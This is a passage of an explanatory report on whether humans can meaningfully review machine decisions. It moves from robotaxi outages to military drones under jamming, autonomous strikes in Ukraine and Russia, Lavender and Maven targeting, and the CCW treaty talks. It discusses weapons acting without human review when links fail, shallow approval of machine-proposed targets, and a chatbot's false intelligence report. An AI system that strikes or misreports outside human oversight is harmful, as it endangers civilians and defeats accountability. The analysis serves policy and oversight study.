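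iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) traces the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered a default of stopping on the spot. One passenger spent almost two hours stuck on an elevated road. By September, Baidu still had not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If iFeng is right, more agents would not have helped. In both cities, though, many cars stopped in traffic because they needed something from outside the car and didn't get it.

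China suspended new robotaxi licences after the failure and began issuing them again in July, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) and San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). A draft mandatory national standard would require a car to handle the situation with its own software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. In the United States, Texas introduced rules in June that require robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

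Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco streets at least twice more. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Keeping cars away from the crowd might have prevented the problem, but marking the area could not have recharged the cars that ran out.

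On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded streets across the Bay Area, and several Waymos caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that this time Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, and that it paused the service at about 11 am. Withdrawing cars early seems the right lesson to have drawn from December, but Waymo can't do this before an event that isn't forecast, such as a substation fire.

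### What armed forces can learn from it

Military fleets face similar bursts of referrals, so their commanders could copy Waymo's alert for sudden increases in any one kind. They could also ground some drones before operators fall behind, as Zoox and now Waymo do with cars.

Other conditions were much easier in San Francisco than they would be in a war. Nobody was trying to deceive the cars or overload the agents. Waymo blames the delays on the volume of requests, not lost connections, but military drones often can't count on a good link. A robotaxi can usually stop without putting anyone in danger, though the ambulance shows that this isn't always true. A drone in the air can wait only as long as its battery lasts, and a ground vehicle that stops near the enemy is an easy target.

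The questions also differ, because one answer applied to every car in the blackout, while knowing whether one truck is carrying a rocket launcher tells an operator little about the next truck. Military operators can still look for facts that many cases share, such as the route of a friendly convoy. If 20 drones each refer a truck from that convoy, a single message with the route could settle all 20 cases. The message would need an expiry time, because an enemy who learned the route could hide a launcher among the trucks.

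The commander could clear the same queue just as quickly by marking every truck on the road as hostile. A person would have made that decision too, but if it was wrong, the drones could carry out 20 mistaken attacks without anyone having looked at a single truck.

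## Radio links, jamming and drones in Ukraine

A drone that refers a doubtful case to a human has to wait for the radio link and then for the operator. In Ukraine, both armies jam each other's radios, so the wait for the link may be longer than the wait for the operator.

### When the link saturates first

The 20 invented drones together refer two cases a minute to the operator. Suppose they share a radio link that carries 4 megabits a second, and each referral includes a ten-second video clip recorded at 2 megabits a second. Each clip is 20 megabits and takes 5 seconds to send, so the link is busy for 10 seconds of each minute. The operator spends 24 seconds on each case and is busy 80 percent of the time. Including waiting time, a case takes about 5.5 seconds to get through the link and 2 minutes to get through the operator's queue and review.

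Suppose the enemy jams the link with radio noise and cuts it to 0.4 megabits a second. Each clip then takes 50 seconds to send. The drones produce two clips a minute, but the link can deliver only 1.2, so the rest pile up on board. After half an hour, 24 clips are waiting, and a clip recorded then reaches the operator about 21 minutes later.

Meanwhile the operator has less to do. With 1.2 cases a minute, the operator is busy 48 percent of the time and answers each case about half a minute after it reaches the screen. If delay were measured only from when cases reach the screen, the service would seem to have improved, so the log needs to record both when the drone referred each case and when it reached the screen.

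The operator's answer also has to reach the drone. Jamming affects receivers, so a jammer close to the drone can block the answer even while the drone's pictures get through. If that happens, a drone under management by consent doesn't attack, but one under management by exception attacks even if the operator sent a veto.

### What an operator loses when the drone sends less

A drone can get more cases through a jammed link by sending smaller files. The table uses invented file sizes and ignores the extra data that a real radio link needs.

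| What the drone sends | Size | Time at 4 megabits a second | Time at 0.4 megabits a second | Share of the jammed link's time at two cases a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clip | 20 megabits | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 167% |
| Three-second clip | 6 megabits | 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds | 50% |
| Still | 200 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds | 13% |
| Crop | 20 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 1% |
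| Compressed features | 1 kilobyte | 0.002 seconds | 0.02 seconds | Under 0.1% |

A still image gets through easily, but it doesn't show whether a boat is turning or whether the people on deck are hauling in a net. Cropping it to the object also removes the surroundings, which might show that a truck is parked outside a clinic.

Compressed features are numbers that the drone's software extracts from an image. Another program can compare them with the features of known vessels, but a person can't judge a boat from them. The operator would see little more than a label and a confidence score, so they could check the computer's conclusion no better than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could.

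The software also chooses which still to send. If it sends the one with the highest confidence score, the operator sees the boat when it looked most like the target.

Weaker evidence can also make the operator the bottleneck. If a still takes 30 seconds to judge instead of 24, two cases a minute fill all the operator's time. It may be better to send the still first and the clip only on request. If the operator requested the clip in one case out of four, the jammed link would be busy 55 percent of the time.

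Other remedies keep the full video but change how it travels. A relay drone can hover partway and pass the signal on, though losing the relay cuts off every drone that depends on it. Some attack drones in Ukraine unwind a fibre-optic cable as they fly, and radio jamming can't affect the signal it carries. But the spool adds weight, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and a swarm would have to keep its cables from tangling.

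The drones can also store cases until the link recovers. Suppose the link fails completely for ten minutes and the drones save 20 cases. Once restored, a 4-megabit link can send all 20 clips in less than two minutes. But the drones keep referring new cases, and the operator can handle only half a case a minute more than they refer, so the backlog takes about 40 minutes to clear. That delay may be acceptable for mapping minefields, but it is too long for tracking a moving truck.

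### Why attack drones guide themselves at the end

The radio link is most likely to fail in the last stretch of an attack, when the drone is far from its operator, close to enemy jammers and often low enough for buildings or hills to block the signal. Makers have responded with drones that guide themselves once a person has used the link to choose the target. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith describes examining systems in March 2026 that required a human to choose the target but could then complete the strike under jamming.

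In such an attack, the operator's decision is slightly out of date by the time the drone hits. A drone that loses its link 600 metres from the target and flies at 20 metres a second is out of the operator's control for 30 seconds. Someone on foot can cover about 40 metres in that time, and the operator can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target.

Fink and Westlake, whose company sells software for coordinating drones through jamming, warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of bad information, and that there may be little chance to correct it once communications begin to fail. They report that Ukrainian forces have developed practical thresholds for how reliable information must be before a mission, but that many apply only to one unit or system.

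### One operator and several cargo drones

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (6 November 2026) described a different arrangement, already in use for carrying supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes, the stage that the attack drones complete without an operator.

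The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. But it is promoting the technology, and it gives neither the original number of deliveries nor the number of drones per operator.

The manual stage limits how quickly one operator can bring in drones. If it took three minutes per drone, the limit would be 20 an hour, however many were in the air. Staggering take-offs helps because the drones then tend to arrive one at a time.

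Electronic warfare can affect the drones, because an operator can't take manual control without a working link. The ministry calls them invulnerable to it because they don't need GPS, but it also credits "secure communications" with keeping them on course.

### Attacks in which nobody chose the target

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier, as described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone maker. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. In that mode, they searched a set area and attacked what they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "Everything it sees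 will be killed" and that there was no video or connection.

The conclusion that the autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers is based on thin evidence. Piloted drones sent to the area afterwards found "a couple" of dead soldiers, according to InternetUA (2026). There was no video, so nobody could watch the attacks or see what the other drones hit. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy's company says it has not repeated the test, and a Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

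Small Wars Journal reported in June that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. If that step is a separate approval for each interception, one operator taking 24 seconds per approval would need almost 26 minutes to release all 64. Against a mass attack, the battery would need several operators, approvals that cover a group of targets, or no approval.

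Ukrainian investigators say Russia also lets software choose the final target. Their main example is a small winged drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage.

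According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It hit a building on the way. The deaths therefore came from a failure to fly over an obstacle, not from a mistaken choice of target. A pilot with a working video link might still have prevented them. The investigators work for one side in the war, but wreckage that others can examine is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's account of its own test.

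### Rules for a lost link

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. It can circle and try to reconnect, climb to find a clearer signal, land or fly home. An armed drone can also continue to a target that a person has already approved, or look for a target itself. Flying home saves the drone, but it requires navigation that works under jamming and may lead the enemy to the operator.

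A lost-link rule sets what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator, so an enemy who can jam the link can choose when and where the drone does it. If the rule sends all 20 drones home, one jammer can drive them all from the area. If it has them attack whatever they find, the same jammer removes human review from the whole fleet. A sensible rule would depend on what each drone was doing. A scout could go home, a drone seconds away from an approved target could finish its attack, and a drone still waiting for an operator's decision on a doubtful target could leave that target alone.

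The United States once had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version of Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that such a weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack new targets by itself if communications failed.

The January 2023 replacement doesn't contain that sentence. The Department of Defense now requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A drone without a link can't get more input, so it has to break off when its time runs out. Until then, this rule doesn't require it to stop just because the link has failed.

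The change matters less than it seems, because even in 2012 a weapon that broke the rule could go ahead if senior officials approved it. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon that can choose its own targets after losing contact counts as autonomous, so it needs senior approval before development and again before use. There are a few exceptions, such as defending bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks. An operator can't avoid the approval requirement by naming "a particular model of tank" as the target, because the directive doesn't count a type of object as a specific target.

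The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Senior officials can approve them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The primer adds that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the text within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

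### Moving the decision to before launch

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that jamming makes human control an illusion. Once a drone loses contact, it follows only the instructions it received before launch, and its operators have chosen a category of target without seeing the object itself or the people near it. Prosecutors would struggle to hold a commander responsible, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants a treaty that places duties on states and liability on the companies that build these weapons.

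Some supporters of autonomous weapons want drones that don't need to refer doubtful cases to a human, because jamming can block referral. The Congressional Research Service says the main expected use of such weapons is in operations without reliable communications.

Others argue that a human still makes the decision, but earlier, when a commander sets the area, the types of target and a time limit, and that the commander remains responsible for the result. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person.

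That earlier decision is more reliable when its limits on time and area are tighter. Suppose a commander checks a stretch of road and sees no civilians, and civilian vehicles enter it at random, once every three hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 5 percent within ten minutes, 28 percent within an hour and 63 percent within three hours. If the area were three times as large, and vehicles therefore entered it three times as often, the chance within ten minutes would be 15 percent.

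By this standard, the limits in the Ukrainian test were poor. The drones had a set area, but according to Kokhanovskyy they would attack anything they detected in it. Even tight limits can't settle cases that depend on what somebody does after launch. For example, the laws of war protect a soldier who surrenders, but a commander can't know an hour earlier who will surrender.

Pre-set limits can therefore reasonably replace referral when the target is easy to recognise and the area is unlikely to change, as with a column of tanks on an empty road, but they work poorly for the doubtful cases that drones would otherwise refer to a human. A drone could attack clear targets within its limits and leave doubtful ones alone until it regained contact. Some real targets would then escape, and an enemy could help more of them escape by disguising tanks as farm machinery.

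States disagree about whether to make such limits binding. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to preserve meaningful human control. Days later, a UN conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia objected, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

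## Sensor networks, target lists and the volume of human review

Cameras, microphones and radars on the ground usually have better links than a drone near the front, but there can be far more of them. Suppose a network has 10,000 sensors and each refers one doubtful case a day. At 24 seconds a case, review takes 67 hours a day. If the cases arrive evenly, four operators must be on duty at all times to keep utilisation at about 70 percent.

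Four operators are affordable, but that number assumes one case per sensor per day, which is a low rate. A microphone that classifies one sound a minute and is right 99.9 percent of the time makes 1.4 mistakes a day. If each sensor referred a case every hour, the network would need about 95 operators on duty. Cases also rarely arrive evenly. A thunderstorm that set off 1,000 microphones at once would keep the four operators busy for an hour and 40 minutes.

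Video takes even more work, because without software somebody has to watch it just to find the doubtful cases. Gregory Allen, who writes on military AI, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017 that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors collected. The Pentagon started Project Maven that year to have software find objects in the footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employees objected. According to Defense One (2026), the data company Palantir took over and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, which now also handles command and control, target intelligence and damage assessment. The system also helps to draw up lists of targets.

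### Merging detections

Ukraine listens for Russian attack drones with a network about as large as the invented one. In July 2024 General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe, said it had nearly 10,000 sensors, costing $400 to $500 each. Each is essentially a microphone and a mobile phone on a pole. The sensors send their detections to a central computer, which combines them into tracks for gun crews. Hecker said that in one attack the crews shot down 80 of 84 drones.

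Software merges detections by first looking for sounds that could have come from the same object. If two microphones 5 kilometres apart pick up an engine 100 seconds apart, the sounds could have come from one drone flying at 50 metres a second. The software then fits a path through the matching detections and updates it as more arrive. The gun crew sees one moving symbol on a tablet instead of dozens of alerts.

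Combining detections of the same object into one track can save a lot of work. If each object in the invented network sets off 20 sensors, 10,000 detections become 500 tracks. Even if a track takes a minute to judge, because there is more to look at, the daily review time falls from 67 hours to a little over eight. The operator still decides about every object, provided the software has matched the detections correctly.

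But the software can match detections wrongly. It may merge two drones flying close together, or a drone and an ambulance helicopter, into one track. The operator then makes one decision about two objects without knowing it.

Merging detections can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a noise comes from an attack drone, and that each microphone is five times as likely to report a drone if it does. Three independent detections raise the chance to 93 percent. But if all three microphones run the same software and would mistake the same motorcycle for a drone, the second and third detections add no evidence, and the chance is 36 percent. An operator who sees only "93 percent, three sensors" cannot tell whether the detections were independent.

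People also put too much trust in agreement between sources when no computer is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

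Finally, many networks keep a detection only if several sensors agree, which acts as a referral threshold that the operator never sees. Suppose five microphones are in range and at least three must detect a drone. If each has a 90 percent chance of hearing a loud drone, the network keeps the detection 99 percent of the time. If each has only a 30 percent chance of hearing a quieter model, the network keeps the detection 16 percent of the time, although at least one microphone hears the drone 83 percent of the time. The operator's queue would be short and the tracks mostly real, so there would be little reason to suspect that the rule was discarding quiet drones.

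Longo (2026), whose *Crisis Governance at the Joints* examines drone swarms in disaster response, notes that software has already filtered, fused, scored and prioritized the data operators see. The display could at least show how many sensors in range detected nothing and whether any classified the sound differently. This adds a few seconds per track, which is manageable when the network has just cut the load by seven-eighths.

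### The radar filters of February 2023

Air defence radars have always discarded most of what they detect. A radar picks up birds, weather and slow-moving clutter, so its software uses "velocity gates" to filter out anything below a set speed. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which monitors the airspace of the United States and Canada, changed some of these gates after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the continent in early February 2023. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, had admitted that NORAD failed to detect earlier balloons.

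With the gates changed, operators saw smaller and slower objects and had more tracks to review. Between 10 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three objects, one off northern Alaska, one over the Yukon and one over Lake Huron. A Pentagon official said the closer radar scrutiny might partly explain why so many objects had turned up. President Biden later said the three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

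The old filter missed real surveillance balloons, and the new one produced referrals that probably needed no action. NORAD's change was the reverse of threshold drift, and it was made openly after a known failure. But each case took far longer than 24 seconds, because fighters had to go and look, and even that didn't always settle the matter. On 11 February pilots investigated a radar contact over Montana and found nothing. Officials later thought the contact was the object shot down over Lake Huron the next day.

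When a sensor network can't distinguish a hobby balloon from a spy balloon, the people sent to look at the object have to do the hard part of the review. Planners who widen a filter to let more detections through also need to count those people.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

A list of proposed targets is also a queue of cases referred to a human. The best-known dispute about how people review such a list concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, had marked about 37,000. They also said that the army approved wide use of the list early in the war after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate.

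One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the investigation's charge that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the army's rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions.

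The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because both could describe a database that ranks people by cross-referenced signs of membership. The army's statement about its rules doesn't show what tired officers did in October 2023, and the testimony of six anonymous people can't establish how often the short check happened. Logs of handling times and rejections would settle this, but the army hasn't published any.

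If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take 206 hours, or less than three days for ten people working eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, the same ten people would need 11 weeks. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. Checking that the target is a man would catch very few of those errors, because a civilian man with a militant's old phone would pass the check.

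### Maven and the war with Iran

American figures concern speed more than accuracy. In a 2024 Bloomberg article, Katrina Manson quoted a US Army targeting officer who could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The same year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army unit using Maven had about 20 people matching the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The unit's goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

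The faster rate could be harmless if Maven saved time on copying coordinates and looking up records. But Manson also reported that soldiers in the unit identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. If 60 percent were also the share of Maven's proposals that were right, 32 of the 80 targets in an hour would be wrong, and an officer who accepted nearly all 80 would approve most of the wrong ones. These figures are from exercises more than two years ago, and the software has probably improved a lot since.

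American forces used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran. They struck 1,000 targets on the first day, 28 February 2026, in a barrage that Maven made possible, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Keating. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the target list or how long they took. The strikes opened a planned campaign, so the reviewers may have had weeks.

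| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | Time for 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 12.5 hours | 38 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 25 hours |

Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take about 63 eight-hour shifts. A military that can hit that many targets in a day can find 63 people to check them, so volume alone is a weak excuse for a cursory review of a planned strike. It is a better excuse when targets move, because adding reviewers does not extend the time available to check each target.

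One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Keating reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and was probably due to outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report on the inquiry, which found that an intelligence analyst's note had been missed and that the military's systems didn't exchange data. The information that would have saved the school had been recorded but was missing from the file, and a reviewer given another half-hour with that file might well have approved the strike anyway. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

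### A false report with time to spare

In the spring of 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). One of CNN's sources called the finding "entirely false". Forces were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to start, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026).

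This was a single case, not a queue of thousands, and many people handled it. But each later reader relied on the same analyst's finding, so passing the report up the chain added approvals but no evidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always passed on claims without asking where the data came from, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about the source. Someone did catch the error in time, but CNN's sources didn't explain how. That detail would be useful, because reviewers should routinely check whatever that person checked.

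Time per case and quality of review are therefore separate quantities, and it helps to write them separately. If software proposes $N$ targets, a fraction $e$ of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{wrong targets approved} = N\,e\,(1-q)$$

If 10 percent of 1,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers who see only the machine's own summary might catch 5 of the 100 errors and approve the other 95. With an up-to-date map of schools and clinics, they might catch 60, perhaps in the same 45 seconds. Extra time helps only if it raises $q$, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and without new information it soon stops doing so. A very short review can bring $q$ close to zero even when reviewers could open the right information with one click.

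### Does reviewing each case still make sense?

Some critics think that human approval has already become a formality. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time available to intervene. Longo describes how, inside an organisation, a legal duty becomes a dashboard prompt that the operator has to click. The operator stays formally responsible but loses any practical chance to stop, disagree or read the situation differently, and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the laws of war treat each attack as the result of a distinct decision, whereas in a network of sensors and drones an attack emerges from many small steps.

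The evidence supports the critics' description of some systems, but it doesn't show that review has to end up this way. An operator who gets 24 seconds, a clear picture of a boat and the coastguard's schedule can make a real decision. The critics' case is strongest where reviewers have no independent source of information, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Others want people to judge groups, areas and rules rather than individual targets. Commanders don't inspect each tank in an enemy column before ordering an attack on it, and a commander who gives orders to a whole swarm already works this way. One decision then covers many cases, so the human workload stops growing with the number of sensors.

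The safety of approving targets as a group depends on how uniform the group is. Suppose a commander approves an attack on 20 vehicles, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being military. The chance that all 20 are military is 36 percent, and on average one is civilian. At 99.9 percent per vehicle, the chance that all are military rises to 98 percent. Ships in a naval formation might meet that standard, but trucks on a public road won't. Ramos makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

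The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects such as a bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but may be full of civilians by the afternoon. The paper also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because a person's status can change in a moment through injury or surrender.

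The remaining option is to generate fewer cases. If targeting software stops proposing doubtful names, nobody attacks those people unless another source identifies them. This differs from loosening a drone's threshold, which leaves the machine to decide alone on the doubtful boats it no longer refers. Cutting $N$ by dropping the weakest proposals also lowers $e$ and gives reviewers more time for the rest, but it keeps some real enemies off the list.

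Limiting the number of proposals may have a smaller downside than it seems. Steckler finds that AI significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. But armies under pressure tend to seek more targets. One of *+972*'s sources said that commanders kept demanding more, and another said that a lower cut-off score brought in police and civil defence workers. A limit on proposals would need someone with the authority to refuse such demands.

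A navy could combine these options by approving attacks on warships one formation at a time, reviewing every truck individually, and never proposing a person as a target based on a phone record alone. It would be a mistake to choose group approval because the queue is too long, since the length of the queue doesn't show how alike the cases are.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't require a person to approve each target and leaves room for decisions about groups of targets. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that this standard means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, not manual control of the weapon.

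The directive sets some limits on grouping. An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole type of target. A weapon that attacks only the selected group still counts as semi-autonomous. Designers must also make the controls understandable to trained operators, show operators clearly what the system is doing, and give them a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions.

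The directive sets no minimum time per target and no maximum number of targets per reviewer. It also applies to weapons, so software that only writes a target list mostly falls outside it. If an officer accepts a target that Maven proposed and a cruise missile flies to those coordinates, a human has selected the target under the directive, whether the decision took 45 seconds or a week.

The laws of war fill part of this gap, because they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Lawyers can disagree about what is feasible during a missile attack. But in a planned campaign, the attacker chooses how many targets to strike on the first day, so it can hardly claim that the rush made proper checks impossible.

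### The UN conference of November 2026

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Their group of experts worked on draft rules from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could cover approving single targets or whole groups. The July 2026 draft kept a requirement for human judgement and control, with four practical measures, and a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. But it dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC wanted restored.

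Russia and the United States argued that existing law is enough, according to a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The experts' chair said other countries had replied that existing law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, so it may leave nobody accountable.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. JURIST reports that the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an agreement. States will decide only after that whether it will be binding.

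The Swiss president of the conference called the agreement to hold more talks a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

Even a binding treaty might not cover the reviews described here. Under the UN definition that JURIST cites, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A person approved the names from Lavender, the strike on Minab and the plan to board the Chinese ship, so a treaty using that definition would not apply to any of the three, and only existing law would govern them.
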